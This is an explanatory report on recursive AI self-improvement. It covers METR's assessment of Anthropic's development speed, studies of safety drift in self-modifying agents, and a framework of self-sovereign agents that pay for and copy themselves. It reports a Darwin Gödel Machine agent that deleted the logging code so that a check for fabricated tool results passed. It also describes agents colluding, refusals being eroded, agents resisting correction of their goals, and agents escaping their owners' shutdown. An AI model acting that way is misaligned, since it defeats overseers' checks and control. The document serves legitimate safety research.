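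More computing power can hide this weakness. In the half-automated example, A keeps doubling at even intervals if the computing power behind the AI researchers grows by about 41 per cent with each doubling. The world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. The pace of progress can therefore hold steady or even rise when the loop is weak, as long as chip purchases continue. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also notes that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each further improvement takes more work.

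Slow experiments can limit progress more than the example suggests. If a ten-week project includes three weeks of training runs that nobody can shorten, doing everything else instantly makes it only 3.3 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on the final training of its models. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report for the research group Epoch AI in which the economist Phil Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay an explosion even after AI has automated research.

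It is also unclear whether better software helps without more computing. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is software quality and T is training computing. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues also give another possible explanation for the finding, which is that researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because they expected large runs, and might find other methods if chips became scarce.

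AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. If two necessary processes each use half the computing and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55 per cent of what it was. Even if that process needed no computing, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because of the part that AI can't improve.

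### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, two of them at METR, tried to quantify the feedback loop. They test whether AI capabilities would accelerate with people and chips held constant, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This condition is weaker than an explosion to infinity, and it requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1.

One estimate of the return to research, which corresponds to λ/β, compares how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. In the simple equation, λ and β are then about equal, which is the boundary between progress slowing down and speeding up.

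Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one measure of capability.

The remaining quantity is how much each extra point raises research effort. This increase must be at least 15 per cent for the product to exceed 1. At that rate, the 4.5 points from one doubling would double research effort, just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time.

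The actual figure appears to be lower. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 ECI points. At the start of that period, estimates of how much AI sped up engineering varied and didn't clearly show any gain. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the effect grew evenly from nothing to fourfold over the 16 points, productivity rose 9 per cent with each point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and an engineer's productivity is only part of research effort. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining but is strengthening.

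The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. One listed estimate is that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. If that is right and research effort still tripled, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the claimed fourfold productivity gain would exceed it. But if Claude only doubled productivity, the return is about 4 per cent a point, which is below the threshold on either estimate. An average over 16 points is also a poor guide to the latest few, which matter most for what happens next.

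A different approach gives a similar result. If laboratories spend their money efficiently, the strength of the feedback depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this share would have to be between about half and all of the budget for each improvement to speed up the next. They believe the current share is still well below that, but they have no data. OpenAI said in July 2026 that internal coding's share of its research computing had grown a hundredfold in six months, but the starting share isn't public.

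They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code against a test, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only narrow capabilities, so AI's ability to improve algorithms could accelerate while its ability to do work that is hard to check improves much more slowly.

### Anthropic's measures of its own speed

Laboratories have the data that would settle much of this, and Anthropic has published more than most. Its *When AI builds itself* traces the company's development work from code written by hand, through chatbots that supplied short snippets, to agents that write and edit whole files. It reports that contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It also compares research decisions made by people and models, and reports that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the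 time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output, not that they multiplied it by eight. The calculation assumes that each new line is as good and as concise as an old one, which is a strong assumption given how easily agents write code. Others at METR disagree with the calculation, and Kwa adds that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

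Self-reported gains are larger still. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these informal Slack polls very little weight, and it warns that people judge their own speed-up unreliably. In its early 2025 trial with open-source programmers, AI tools made tasks take 19 per cent longer. When METR (2026) repeated the exercise with later tools, programmers from the original group took an estimated 18 per cent less time and new recruits 4 per cent less, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included zero. METR thinks the real gain may be much larger, because the repeat trial left out some of the programmers and tasks that AI helps most. In the survey of 349 technical workers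 in METR's *Featured Research*, the median self-reported gain in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, far below the Anthropic figure.

Even an accurate figure for individual productivity wouldn't directly show how much faster overall progress is. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress through individual productivity would take roughly ten times the uplift Anthropic was then observing. Redwood doubted that the uplift was as high as fourfold.

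In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the case, including some unpublished material, and concluded in May that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion.

### METR's November assessment

METR had much deeper access for its November study. Its staff worked on Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models, records of training and efficiency, headcounts, and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 people.

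The headline finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence. METR said the true multiple could well be closer to 1.3 or 3. The best public support is Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier calculation in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that only Anthropic can use, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

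METR was confident that faster growth in training computing hadn't caused the change. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, as METR estimated, then progress without AI's help would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate. But the evidence that AI caused the acceleration is weaker than the evidence that progress accelerated. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. A new method can also speed up progress without AI having done the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

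The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on other tasks. METR also considered that Anthropic's growth in 2023–2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. It also listed reasons its estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates had risen again very recently.

Anthropic redacted evidence that included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In the public version, METR says it saw no significant limit on algorithms, chips or data for the next 12 months, but readers can't see why. METR isn't confident in this finding, since its view changed several times as more information came in. The missing analysis is probably the report's most damaging gap for the dispute about an explosion, because whether the loop keeps strengthening depends on those bottlenecks.

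Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the causes leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for such assessments, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

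Even if METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, that wouldn't show that λ − β, or its equivalent for a partly automated laboratory, is positive. Moving from unaided people to people with capable assistants could double the pace once without causing any further acceleration. Inputs also increased. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to company figures in a chart that Willison (2026) describes. Some of the acceleration at such companies may come from buying far more AI labour, which would appear in the equation as a rise in C.

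### Google DeepMind and the limits of automated research

Google DeepMind made similar claims in November with less evidence. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had helped speed up the development of Gemini, its main family of models, and that people would continue to oversee the process. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026) reports that in parts of the research process, models test hypotheses, build and train trial models, and evaluate the results. It adds that agents directly control a share of Gemini's computing and run experiments on it, and that Google expects this share to grow.

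The loop isn't closed, since no automatic process produces the next Gemini. *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (unwire.hk, 2026) points out that the interview also didn't include the size of the improvement or a description of the full training process. Kavukcuoglu's statements are evidence that agents have taken over some experimental work at a second large laboratory, but they can't help estimate how strong the feedback is.

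*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested what agents can do without people steering them. It gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and they couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged the results, and they knew the subject far better than an ordinary reviewer would.

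The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either research question, and the original authors rejected both AI-written papers. Two cases are too few to estimate a general success rate. The original authors also knew their own findings, which might have made them less open to a different approach. The study dates from July 2026, so it doesn't cover the internal models behind METR's later figures. Still, it fits with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant rather than by working independently.

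### The dispute over a near-term explosion

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the process is well under way. He says that the pace has doubled, that METR saw no clear bottleneck, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year off. He allows that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear. Ajeya Cotra of METR reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that a system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

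The best argument for this side is that L, the economist's variable for research labor, could grow enormously. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow within a year or two from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them agents that work around the clock. Even with sharply diminishing returns, a hundredfold increase in researchers might produce a great deal of progress. If λ were only 0.3, it would roughly quadruple the rate of discovery.

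Some observers have moved towards this view. In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. By November, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he was extrapolating from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

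Opponents mostly accept that AI is speeding up research, but they doubt that each improvement will speed up the next. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot clears the low branches very quickly, which looks like a great increase in productivity until only the high fruit remains. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, which better code may not supply. Basil Halperin, one of Cunningham's co-authors, suggests that the economy may not grow fast enough to pay for the chips. Politics is another obstacle, as local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

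In a METR forecasting study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a proven record of accurate predictions, gave 8 per cent. These old forecasts now look low because progress at one company apparently doubled within 14 months, though METR used a different measure.

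Much of the disagreement is about whether agents can acquire taste, which researchers use to mean a sense of which questions and results are worth pursuing. If they can, the human share of the work could shrink quickly and the feedback would strengthen. If not, engineering will get easier, but choosing what to build will limit progress. Kirgis and colleagues' result supports the second view for mid-2026 agents, while Anthropic's comparison of research decisions suggests that the gap is closing. Neither shows how the need for experiments changes once ideas become plentiful.

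Confident claims on either side go beyond the evidence. The data support a substantial acceleration at Anthropic on tasks that are easy to check, but not a forecast that it will continue by itself, which would require several years of growth rates or knowledge of how much each input contributed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and running models, along with the share of technical advances that AI produced. They also propose randomly assigning research teams different amounts of staff and computing power, which would be expensive but would measure the bottleneck directly.

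### A single agent with a rented model

For the freelancing agent, C is the computing it can afford. If it makes a profit of $500 a month, it would need 44 months to pay for a search on the scale of the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 run, and several new generations of models would probably have come out by then. Cheaper methods, such as keeping notes on failures, do little to change how the agent improves itself.

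METR has measured how much improvement small budgets buy on one well-studied problem, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports METR's rough estimate that human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Six AI models, allowed up to $10,000 each, made only small gains, but they started from a version that people had already improved dozens of times. A neglected scaffold has more easy improvements left, so the freelancing agent's first few edits could be much cheaper than its later ones.

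An agent in a market can also grow by spending what it earns, which the simplest equation leaves out. If its earnings rise in proportion to A and it spends them on computing, C rises with A and the exponent becomes 2λ − β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, the exponent rises from −0.2 to 0.6, so growth accelerates rapidly instead of gradually slowing. Cunningham and colleagues include the same kind of loop for a whole AI firm. For a freelancer, though, proportional earnings growth is a generous assumption, because the number of jobs is limited and a client who needs a small bug fixed won't pay ten times as much for a better agent to fix it.

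The rented model also limits how far the agent can improve. The agent can improve its prompts, tools and memory, but once these work well, most of its remaining failures will come from the model, which it can't change. The result is a small burst of improvement that then levels off. The closest thing to a direct test of whether each improvement speeds up the next is Weco's comparison of an evolved improver with a human-made one, which found no difference between them.

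A better model from the supplier raises that limit, so the agent's rate of progress is roughly the model's rate of improvement plus the scaffold's. If laboratories improve their models faster, the agent's earnings could grow faster each year even though its own ability to find improvements hasn't changed. An owner could separate the two effects by running the old and new scaffolds on the same model.

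Market agents get this benefit only when laboratories release their models. Several of the models behind Anthropic's faster pace in METR's study were still internal, so the company's own researchers could use them before any freelancing agent could rent one.

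## What goes wrong when an agent changes itself repeatedly

An agent's test scores can rise while it gets worse at things the tests don't measure, such as refusing harmful requests or sticking to what its owner asked for. Before anyone had built self-modifying agents, some theorists argued that a rational agent would protect its own goals. Their argument rests on assumptions that current agents don't meet, and experiments have since found several ways that agents become less safe as they change.

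### The argument that rational agents protect their goals

In 2008, Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals. Such a system picks the actions that best serve its current goal. Rewriting that goal is usually a bad choice, because a future version with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. If the freelancing agent's goal is to satisfy clients, it should reject an edit that would make it pursue profit alone, because fewer clients would end up satisfied.

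In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate changes in a particular way. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the utility function (or the rule for choosing actions) that the agent will use from the next step on. The agent can make any such change at any time.

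Suppose the freelancing agent's utility each month is the share of its clients who are satisfied. It has two options for the next ten months. It can keep this function and satisfy 80 per cent of clients. Or it can switch to a function that always returns 1, after which it would have no reason to do good work and would satisfy only 10 per cent. Ignoring any discount for later months, the totals depend on how the agent evaluates the options:

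| Method of evaluation | Keep the function | Switch to a constant 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present function, allowing for changed behaviour | 8 | 1 | Keep |
| Future function | 8 | 10 | Switch |
| Present function, assuming unchanged behaviour | 8 | 8 | Either |

Everitt and colleagues call the agent in the top row realistic. They prove that if it starts out choosing optimally, every later version will also act optimally by the original utility function. Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal agent does not modify itself, which left open whether other optimal agents would.

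The agent in the middle row is hedonistic, so the switch to a constant 1 is always optimal for it. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep collecting its meaningless utility. The agent in the bottom row is ignorant of how the change would affect its behaviour. It has no reason to prefer either option, so it could damage itself by accident.

Protecting a goal is also a problem if the goal is wrong. A realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function. If they meant it to learn its goal gradually, it might stop learning and keep its first guess. Everitt and colleagues list both problems with the stable agent their theorem describes.

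### Why present agents need not be stable

Both arguments assume that the agent has a definite utility function, can foresee what each modification will do, and picks the best option. Everitt and colleagues regard relaxing the assumption about foresight as an important next step. The freelancing agent satisfies none of the three assumptions. Its goal is spread across several components, so it has no single function for evaluating an edit.

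An agent that keeps whatever edits score well doesn't need foresight. Suppose an edit raises the freelancing agent's bug-fixing score by two points but halves how often it refuses to write malicious software. A realistic agent that valued both would weigh the two effects against each other, but a loop that tests only bug-fixing would keep the edit.

Small losses can also build up unnoticed. An edit that makes an agent 1 per cent less likely to refuse a harmful request would be almost impossible to detect in a test of 60 tasks. After a hundred such edits, the agent would refuse only about 37 per cent as often as it did at the start.

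Even a realistic agent might tamper with the evidence it receives. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that is rewarded for winning. Their theorem implies that the agent won't replace its utility function with a constant, but it doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program to report victories that never happened.

### How far test results support each change

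If an agent keeps changing itself until it passes a test, the result can be misleading even when the test measures the right thing. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves that, under a certain condition, results on past examples still support a guarantee about new ones.

One example is a program that learns to label numbers as positive or negative cases by fitting a polynomial curve. A curve of degree 1, a straight line, can produce every possible labelling of two points, but not of three. A curve of degree 19 can do so for 20 points, so it could fit 20 examples perfectly even if the labels were chosen by coin toss. A perfect score would therefore be no reason to trust its answer on the next example. A program that raises the degree whenever doing so improves the fit can reach this point through steps that each look like progress.

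The largest number of points that a family of predictors can label in every possible way is its VC dimension. Let G be the set of all predictors that an agent could reach under its own rule for modifying itself. Wang and colleagues prove that a standard learning guarantee survives if and only if there is a fixed, finite number K such that

VC(G) ≤ K

The guarantee is that, given enough examples, the agent will very probably do almost as well as the best predictor in G, wherever the examples come from. The number of examples needed rises roughly in proportion to K, so if G has no limit, no number is always enough. The condition applies to everything the agent could reach, taken together, because a long series of versions can between them fit almost any data, even if each version is simple.

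K is a constant here and doesn't depend on how much data the agent has. A second theorem instead sets a cap for each sample size, so an agent with little data may reach only a small set of predictors. It also requires each change to bring a clear improvement on separate validation data.

The proofs need several assumptions:

- The examples are independent draws from one source that doesn't change, and the validation examples are independent of those used for training.
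- The error on any single example has an upper limit.
- The agent changes one kind of component at a time. If it changes its memory and its tools together, the cap has to cover every combination that it could reach.
- Only the number of examples matters, not the computing time.

A freelancing agent would violate the first assumption almost at once, since demand shifts and its own reputation affects which clients come to it.

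Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that loses the theorem's guarantee won't necessarily fail, because large neural networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts. Meeting the theorem's condition doesn't ensure a useful guarantee either. A scaffold of at most one megabyte around a fixed, deterministic model can take only finitely many forms, which limits the VC dimension to about 8 million. That meets the condition, but a useful worst-case guarantee would require millions of test tasks, and the Darwin Gödel Machine tested most of its agents on 60 or fewer. Even so, its overfitting was moderate, since most of its gain on Polyglot carried over to the full benchmark.

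The theorem shows that the amount of testing an agent needs depends on how freely it can change itself. It covers only performance on the measured task, so an agent could keep the guarantee for bug-fixing and still stop refusing to write malicious software.

### Drift through changed weights

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this sort of side effect in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" for self-modification that goes in an unintended direction and has undesirable or harmful results. They looked for it in agents' weights, memory, tools and workflows.

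To study changes to a model's weights, the researchers tested Absolute Zero, a method in which a model writes its own coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. A program checks the answers, so the model needs no outside data. The researchers compared four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code.

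| Model | Safe answers on HarmBench | Refusals on RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 64.0% → 59.5% | – |
| 14B base | 64.8% → 57.0% | – |
| 7B coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| 14B coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All four models also became less safe on two other sets of harmful requests. Shao and colleagues repeated the training on the 7B models, testing them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

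Another agent, SEAgent, was built from the model UI-TARS-7B-DPO. It operates a computer through its screen and trains on tasks it generates from its recent failures. In a safety test for computer-use agents, it completed the unsafe action in 39.5 per cent of cases before this training and 55.3 per cent after. The rate rose from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent on phishing websites but fell from 44.4 to 12.5 per cent on CAPTCHA tasks. Some of the overall rise may come from greater skill, because an agent that finishes more tasks will also finish more harmful ones. But the trained agent also carried out harmful instructions that the original had explicitly refused, which greater skill doesn't explain.

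Self-training clearly changed these models, since the researchers ran the same tests before and after. It's less clear whether it mattered who chose the training material. Shao and colleagues found that safety declined even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful, and they suggest that safety training is often shallow and wears off easily. If so, ordinary further training by people might do similar damage, and comparing a model with its earlier self can't rule that out. The coder models also refused only about a third of the malicious requests before self-training, so the results are weak evidence about models with stronger safeguards.

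### Drift through memory

Memory can greatly change an agent's behaviour even when its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent called SE-Agent three rounds of practice on SWE-bench, during which it wrote notes on useful strategies. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger model than those in the weight experiments. With the notes, its refusal rate for malicious requests in RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

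The model clearly could refuse, so the notes must have weakened a working safeguard. But because the comparison was with no notes, it doesn't show whether the agent's own strategies caused the harm or whether any long text about completing coding tasks would have had the same effect.

A separate experiment tested whether agents learn bad shortcuts from past success. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which some action had earned good feedback. They gave seven models a new query for which that action was wrong. In one case, a medical agent whose reassuring answers had earned good feedback told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the shortcut in more than 60 per cent of cases, while none of the seven did so without the history.

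This is good evidence that a biased memory can cause harm, but people wrote the biased memories, so it doesn't show how often agents would acquire them. In a simulation of customer service, an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B kept its own records while dealing with 100 rounds of users, and the researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. One lucky outcome can evidently change an agent's policy, but a single simulated run can't show how common this is.

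Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied a similar effect with explicit rewards. They use the title's term for a shift in which recent feedback comes to outweigh what the agent learned in training. The agents' code and weights stay fixed during the experiment, although the paper describes the agents as self-evolving. A program adds each agent's past decisions and rewards to its prompt. An agent that stored and reused this record itself would be changing its own memory.

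In one test, agents solved mathematics problems either directly, at a cost of 0.2, or with a coding tool, at a cost of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Using the tool wastes 0.5 on an easy problem that the agent can solve either way. On a hard problem, the tool is worth the extra 0.5 if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

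The researchers gave the agents zero to five easy problems, followed by hard ones. Besides the ordinary Qwen3-4B, they tested two versions they had trained to use the tool appropriately. They trained one with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, and the other with GRPO, which uses scores for the model's own attempts.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems | Accuracy on hard problems |
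|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

Both versions with extra training started out more accurate than the ordinary model, but after only five easy problems they were slightly less accurate than it.

The word "tipping" seems too strong for these results, though. Han and colleagues place the sharpest drop in tool use between the second and third rounds, but in their figures all three Qwen models had their largest drop earlier, and the decline looks fairly steady overall. It also resembles language models' usual tendency to continue patterns in the prompt. The accumulated history caused the change by triggering that tendency, and deleting the history would probably undo it. GPT-4.1-mini distinguished easy problems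 from hard ones more reliably, and its tool use fell least.

### Drift that spreads between agents

Agents that share a history can also learn from one another. Han and colleagues had eight copies of Qwen3-8B play a game in which each decided whether to collude. Colluders' capital grew by 20 per cent if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20 per cent if too few did. Agents that stayed out kept what they had either way. After each of three rounds, all the agents saw what the others had done.

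When collusion needed four agents to succeed, 76.8 per cent of the untrained agents colluded. Training against collusion cut this to 57.1 per cent with DPO and 35.7 per cent with GRPO, but the rate climbed again in later rounds. In one game, five agents colluded at first, then seven, then all eight, and some of the newcomers cited the earlier success in their reasoning. When collusion needed six or eight agents, early attempts failed and the rate often fell almost to zero.

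Experience can move agents back towards their trained behaviour or away from it, depending on which is more profitable. In this game, colluding is the profitable choice once an agent expects at least three others to collude. The experiment shows that the training against collusion was already too weak to withstand that incentive before the agents had any history, and that they learned from the history when colluding would be profitable.

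A bargaining test gave a more encouraging result. Eight agents were each told to push a shared number up or down over six rounds. The researchers counted a violation whenever an agent failed to do so, even if it proposed leaving the number unchanged, which might be a sensible compromise in a real negotiation. Violations increased for the ordinary Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini, and in some line-ups for the larger GPT-4.1. They stayed low throughout for a Qwen3-4B trained for its role with DPO.

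### Tools and workflows that expose old weaknesses

When agents write tools for themselves, a mistake in one job can recur in many later ones. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent could write a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it in a task where security mattered, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a malicious file path. On average, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely, ranging from 56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 per cent for GPT-4o.

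These figures don't show that self-modification made the agents worse, because there is no comparison with agents that wrote fresh code each time. The models may write insecure code in general. Often the stored tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly, which accounted for 40 of the 68 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet.

The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The best model, Qwen3-235B, refused only 7.3 per cent of the time. The prompt had told the models to read mainly the project's description and to use the code only for reference. When the researchers added an instruction to assess safety, the same model refused 69.0 per cent of the time. Much of the failure therefore came from the instructions, but the model still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects, too many for an agent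 to be safe to run freely on the internet.

A system called AFlow spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps that a Qwen2.5-72B agent took on coding problems. The agent refused 36.3 per cent of malicious requests before the changes and 5.6 per cent afterwards, while the success rate of attacks rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. The new workflow made three attempts at each problem and chose the best. This looked harmless, but the chosen attempt tended to be the most detailed one, even when the detail made it more harmful.

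Most of the fall in refusals may come from giving the model three attempts at each request. If the final step always chooses an answer over a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts are refusals. With a 36.3 per cent chance of refusal on each attempt, and independent attempts, that would happen 4.8 per cent of the time, close to the observed 5.6 per cent. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the optimisation didn't make the model itself more willing to write malicious code. The refusal rate would fall much less for a model that refused almost every time.

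### An agent that removed the evidence of a fault

The loss of refusals in these experiments was a side effect, but *Darwin Gödel Machine* also reports a run in which the agent's edit defeated the test it was supposed to pass. The run was meant to reduce how often a model claims to have run a tool when it hasn't.

To catch such reports, the researchers had the scaffold insert markers in the log whenever a tool ran. A checking function then looked for those markers in the model's own text. If it found any, the model had imitated a tool's output without using the tool. The instructions told the agent not to change the markers.

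Agent 114 in the archive removed the code that logged the markers. The checking function then had nothing to detect, so the agent scored highly without solving the problem. Agent 96, from a different line, scored 1.67 without cheating, by improving how the scaffold recorded and checked tool use. The loop could therefore improve agents without cheating, but it didn't reliably favour those improvements.

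The model already tended to invent tool results, but disabling the check required the ability to edit the scaffold, so self-modification was a direct cause of that failure. This doesn't show that the model intended to deceive anyone, because a search that favours high scorers can come across a broken check by chance and build on it. However, the agents cheated more often when the researchers let them see the scoring functions, which suggests that chance wasn't the only factor.

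The theorem on realistic agents wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent changed the evidence and left the measure of success unchanged. The case involves one task and an early system, so it can't show how often newer models would do the same. But any agent that can edit the records its evaluator relies on has the same opportunity.

### Flaws that later versions inherit

Someone could also deliberately corrupt an agent through the tests it learns from. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) that could secretly pass a backdoor on to new copies of itself. Roesner and Kohno (2026) named their study, *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, after this lecture and asked whether a self-modifying coding agent could pass on a flaw in a similar way.

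Roesner and Kohno studied an attacker who supplies a benchmark but can't touch the agent's code or its model. The benchmark leads the agent to write insecure code while it practises. If the agent builds that habit into its own instructions or tools, later versions may write insecure code on ordinary tasks. Roesner and Kohno tried the attack on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent.

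Some of the attacks succeeded against Hyperagents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of late 2025 and newer than most of those in the other experiments, so the weakness isn't confined to small or old models. The flaws often survived further rounds of evolution on clean benchmarks, probably because the loop selects against a flaw only if it lowers the score.

Many of the attempted attacks failed, and success depended on the flaw, the benchmark and the model. The attack failed on the Darwin Gödel Machine until the researchers changed its diagnosis prompt, which is normally worded to elicit general improvements and discourage fixes for particular tasks. They changed the prompt to study how the attack works, but an attacker in their scenario couldn't have changed it.

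The base model matters here because it has to write the insecure code rather than refuse. Self-modification makes the damage last. An agent with a fixed scaffold might write bad code during a poisoned test, but it would start the next job unchanged. If the freelancing agent learns from its paid work, it is probably more exposed than a laboratory system, because any stranger who hires it can add to the examples it learns from.

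## How an agent could pay for itself and copy itself

An owner can usually stop a misbehaving agent by ending its process or not paying its bills. Neither would stop an agent that earned its own money and had copies running on other companies' servers. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that such agents are a near-term possibility. They define a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that keeps itself running without human help by acquiring its own resources, moving or copying itself between computers, and changing its methods when conditions change.

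### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues treat self-sovereignty as a matter of degree and divide it into four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Carry out long tasks using a sponsor's accounts, computing and money | The sponsor ends the process or cancels the accounts |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money, cover its running costs and buy its own services | The host shuts down the server or account it depends on |
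| 3. Replicating | Start copies elsewhere and pass on its keys, memory and instructions | Shutdowns happen faster than new copies start |
| 4. Self-adapting | Change its code and methods when markets or platform rules change | Nothing that any single organisation controls |

The freelancing agent is at level 1 while its owner pays for its model and server. It reaches level 2 if the fees it earns cover those costs and it can pay them from its own wallet. The server company could still switch it off, however much money it had.

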